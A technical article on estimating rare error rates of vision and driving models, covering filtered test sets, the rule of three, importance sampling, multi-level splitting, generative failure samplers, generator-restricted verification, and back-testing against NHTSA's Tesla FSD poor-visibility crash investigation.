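| All | 1,000,000 | 21,800 |

The true error rate is 2.18%. The filter removes 90% of the night errors, but the error rate on the kept images is still 2.02% (19,010 out of 941,500), so the loss is hard to detect from the overall rate. A test set of 10,000 kept images would contain about 11 noisy night shots and two errors on them, too few for anyone to recognise a failure mode. Without the filter, the same number of images would include about 100 night shots and 20 errors on them.

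A tester who never looks at the dropped images can't rule out that the model gets all of them wrong. They make up 5.85% of the total, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.90% to 7.75%. Labelling more of the kept images won't narrow this range, because its width is the share of images the filter drops.

### Labelling some of the dropped images

The remedy is to label a random sample of the dropped images and weight the two error rates by the sizes of the groups:

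$$\hat R=(1-d)\,\hat r_{\text{kept}}+d\,\hat r_{\text{dropped}},$$

where $d$ is the share dropped. In the example, 500 labelled images from the dropped group would contain about 24 errors. The estimated error rate for that group would have a margin of about 1.9 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Since the group is only 5.85% of all images, this adds just 0.11 points of uncertainty either way to the overall rate. About 77 of the 500 would be noisy night shots, with some 15 errors among them, so the tester would probably notice the problem too.

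Reviewers shouldn't pick the images that look interesting, because the weights are correct only for a random sample. It's also risky to skip the labelling and give the few kept night shots extra weight instead. A filter that removes noisy images keeps the least noisy ones, which are probably easier for the model than the removed night shots they would represent.

The tester should report separately what share of the dropped images is invalid for the task, for instance because something covered the lens.

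### The rule of three

For a model that rarely fails, the sample may contain no errors at all. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors on $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

This is the rule of three. To support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester must test 30,000 images and find no errors. One error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim would require about 47,000 images.

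Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of classifying 30,000 images without an error. The labels also have to be extremely accurate, because at the 0.3% rate of wrong labels that Russakovsky and colleagues found in their ImageNet check, a perfect model would appear to make about 90 errors on 30,000 images.

The images must also be independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. For a road-sign classifier, 30,000 separate encounters with signs would come much closer to satisfying the rule than 30,000 consecutive frames from 17 minutes of video.

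The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If 1% of deployment images are noisy night shots, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them, and zero errors on those 300 only supports an error rate below 1% on such shots. For a restricted test set, the limit covers only the kept images. If the filter drops 5.85% of images and nobody examines them, the overall error rate could still be nearly 5.9% even when the model makes no errors on 30,000 kept images. A tester could ignore the dropped images in a claim of this kind only if they made up far fewer than 1 in 10,000 images.

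### Searching for failures under a stated distribution

If failures are concentrated in certain conditions, testers can sample those conditions more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 images taken in thick fog, and 1 in 10,000 deployment images shows thick fog. One in a million deployment images is then a failure in fog. A random sample needs about three million images for a 95% chance of containing even one such failure, while 3,000 foggy images would contain about 30.

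The correction is called importance sampling. If $P$ is the deployment distribution and $Q$ is the one the tester samples from, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

Each failure in fog then gets a small weight, to reflect how rare fog is. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method to estimate very small error rates in language models. It chooses $Q$ with the cross-entropy method, which draws samples, shifts $Q$ towards the ones that failed, and repeats. It also draws a share $\lambda$ of its samples from $P$, which prevents any weight from exceeding $1/\lambda$ and gives the test some chance of finding failures outside the region that $Q$ samples most.

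This approach suits a simulator with a few settings, such as fog density and the height of the sun. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) write in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that it scales poorly to inputs with thousands of values. They instead use multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events.

The tester supplies the network, a distribution $p(x)$ over inputs and a score that reaches zero when the network fails. For a classifier, the score is

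$$s(x)=\max_{i\neq c}\big(z_i(x)-z_c(x)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $c$ is the correct class. The program draws 10,000 inputs from $p$ and keeps the tenth with the highest values of $s$. It copies these until it has 10,000 again and changes each one in many small random steps. The steps follow $p$ but may not take the score below the level the input has already reached. Then the program selects the top tenth again, and it stops when that level reaches zero. If a share $\hat P_k$ of the inputs survives round $k$, the estimated probability of failure is

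$$\hat P_1\times\hat P_2\times\dots\times\hat P_K .$$

Finding a failure with a probability of one in a billion takes about nine rounds. With 1,000 steps per input in each round, the program runs the network fewer than 100 million times. Random sampling would need three billion runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The program also outputs the failures it finds, so the tester can inspect them.

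Webb and colleagues first applied the method to a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had shown that the network violates 172 of the 500 safety properties it was supposed to satisfy. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Ten billion random samples took about 3 minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations.

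For images, Webb and colleagues estimated how often a random change of limited size makes a network misclassify a given picture. For a network with about two million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs, their method took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for five million random samples. The two methods agreed where failures were common enough for random sampling to find them. For rarer failures, they could only check that their estimates stabilized as they increased the number of steps. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also estimates such probabilities by sampling, and its tests include five larger ImageNet networks, such as ResNet50.

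The distribution in these image experiments was uniform over small pixel changes, so a failure probability of $10^{-20}$ does not estimate how often a camera will record an image the network gets wrong. Estimating that would require a distribution that resembles the camera's images.

The program stops and reports zero if its estimate falls below a preset minimum, so a zero doesn't prove that no counterexamples exist. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss counterexamples an attacker would find, because those may be too rare under $p$. It could also miss an abrupt failure like the door model's, which occurs only when one pixel is pure red. If the score doesn't change as the pixel gets redder, images with high scores are no closer to failure than the others, so the rounds make no progress.

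### Generative models that sample failures

More recent work trains or steers generative models to produce failures directly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates errors in a simulated car's sensor readings that lead to collisions at an intersection. In one scenario, where collisions were extremely rare under ordinary sensor noise, 21.34% of the generated samples caused a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none.

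A sampler can have a high failure rate and still miss some kinds of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) also reports coverage, roughly the share of failures from random simulation that have a generated failure nearby.

| Scenario | Generated samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| East | 1.60% | 0.78 |
| West | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| North | 0.48% | 0.90 |
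| South | 21.34% | 0.80 |

In the West scenario, more than half of the known failures had no close counterpart among the generated ones. The true coverage could be even lower, because random simulation may also have missed some kinds of failure. These samplers generate sensor noise rather than images, so the figures don't show how well the approach would work for a vision model.

The 21.34% is also not an estimate of the collision rate, because the sampler deliberately favours collisions. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses how the two rates are related. Suppose a score $g(x)$ guides the sampler, which multiplies the original probability of each case by $e^{\lambda g(x)}$ and rescales the total to 1. If $F$ is the set of failures, their new probability is

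$$P_\lambda(F)=P(F)\;\frac{\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda g(x)}\mid F\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda g(x)}\big]} .$$

If failures occur once in a million cases and their average weight is 1,000 times the overall average, the guided sampler produces about one failure per thousand samples. A tester who knows the weights can convert this rate back into the original one.

The guidance helps only if failures tend to score higher than other cases. A score that rewards fog will lead the search to failures in fog but may steer it away from failures in glare. The original rate also depends on the generative model's $P$. If the model produces fog half as often as the camera records it, and all the failures occur in fog, the corrected estimate will be half the true rate however many samples the tester draws.

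### Proofs about the images a generator can produce

Verification tools try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region. This usually fails over the whole pixel space because the tools find counterexamples that look like static. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) confines the search to images that a generative model can produce.

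They train a variational autoencoder or a GAN on the network's training images and attach its generator $M$ to the front of the network $N$. A tool then looks for latent vectors that cause a violation, with each latent number limited to the range from $-c$ to $c$. For $d$ latent numbers, it tries to prove or refute

$$\varphi\big(N(M(z))\big)\quad\text{for every } z\in[-c,c]^d ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the behaviour the tester requires. The output is a proof, a counterexample that the tester can look at, or "unknown" if the tool can't decide.

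In one test, Toledo and colleagues checked DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images, against ten properties. The properties prohibited sharp turns when the network predicted a low risk of collision. For each property, they ran an attack program five times. The program searches for violations but can't prove there are none.

| Images the search could use | Properties violated | Violations in 50 runs |
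|---|---|---|
| Any image | 10 of 10 | 50 |
| Images from the autoencoder | 6 of 10 | 28 |
| Images from the GAN | 2 of 10 | 9 |

The counterexamples from the unrestricted search looked like static, while those from the generators contained features such as roads, trees and horizons. But the choice of generator changed the number of violated properties from six to two. The eight properties without a violation under the GAN may hold on real camera images, or the GAN may be unable to produce the images that violate them. The search may also have missed some violations.

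Toledo and colleagues measured realism by looking at the counterexamples and testing how well another autoencoder could rebuild each one. On clothing images, the generated counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images, which suggests that the generators left out some of the variety in the real images. The autoencoder's drone images were also blurry, so a search confined to them would be unlikely to find failures caused by camera noise at night.

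The range of the latent numbers also matters. In one setup for the clothing pictures, the attack found violations in 25 of 100 runs with $c=0.25$ and in 95 with $c=1.25$. Toledo and colleagues write that $c=5$ covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that holds only for a single latent number. With 512 independent, normally distributed numbers, as in the drone generators, the box covers 99.97% at $c=5$ and only about 25% at $c=3$. Even complete coverage would apply only to the images the generator produces, not to those the camera takes.

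Proofs required a tiny generator, with two latent numbers and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. With it, one tool produced 25 proofs for the clothing classifier, counting repeated runs on the same properties. The proofs cover every picture this generator can produce within the chosen range, but two numbers can describe very few of the ways clothes differ. The verification tools could not handle the drone network.

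*VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow model, the same type of generative model as Glow, and reports that two verification tools complete its tasks within seconds. A review of such methods, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, concludes that distribution-aware testing finds more meaningful faults but still can't guarantee a network's safety.

### Checking a restriction against documented crashes

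All these methods depend on a sample or model of deployment images, which may omit important conditions. A back-test is a partial check in which the tester collects documented failures from actual use and asks whether the restriction would have kept those scenes.

Official investigations are a good source. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system. The closing record of its preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact.

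In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is a further stage of investigation and not a finding that the system is defective. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will include six more recent incidents that may be related, according to a second NHTSA record of the same title (2026).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks for almost exactly the information a back-test requires. Tesla must state the size of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, and how many examples in each set show fog, glare or airborne dust. NHTSA also asks for counts of correct and incorrect detections, and ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the software. Those answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension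 Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives Tesla until 23 September for other answers, including details of the crashes and copies of relevant tests.

To run a back-test, the tester fixes the restriction and its thresholds before looking at the incidents. The best images are frames from the crashed car's cameras. If those aren't available, the tester can photograph similar scenes with the same type of camera, though the exact glare or dust may be hard to reproduce. NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash includes any in which FSD was active during the last 15 seconds before impact. At 30 frames a second, those 15 seconds contain 450 frames per camera. The tester should record which frames the restriction keeps, because it might keep the clear ones at the start and drop those obscured by glare or dust.

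Different restrictions would probably drop different scenes. Fog reduces contrast, and strong glare turns part of a picture white, so both tend to make an image easier to compress. An upper limit on code length would keep these scenes while dropping noisy night shots. A lower limit meant to exclude blank images could remove the images with the worst glare.

A tester who reuses a set that was filtered for validity on a different task could also lose the most important images. If glare hides the car ahead, annotators can't confirm that it's there, so the filter would remove the image from a test of vehicle detection. But the alleged defect is a failure to notice poor visibility, and for that task the image is valid and its correct label is "degraded".

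Even if the restriction keeps the scenes, the tester still has to run the model on them and check that the scoring counts the failure. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If a model loses the vehicle ahead for the last two seconds before a crash, a score averaged over all frames might barely change, even though those frames matter most.

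Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes an October 2026 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked police car at night. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the tester should list the crash separately from this back-test until they do.

Nine crashes can reveal a gap in a test set but can't rule out others. Even if the nine were a random sample and the restriction kept them all, it could still drop up to 28% of similar crashes, at 95% confidence. But they are not a random sample. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The records also exclude near misses.

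Developers may also fix the known cases without fixing the wider problem. Tesla began work on an update to its detection software the day after it reported the fatal crash, and its own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. A tester who adjusts a restriction until it keeps those nine should therefore check it on incidents that were not used to adjust it, such as any of the six newer ones that NHTSA confirms are related.
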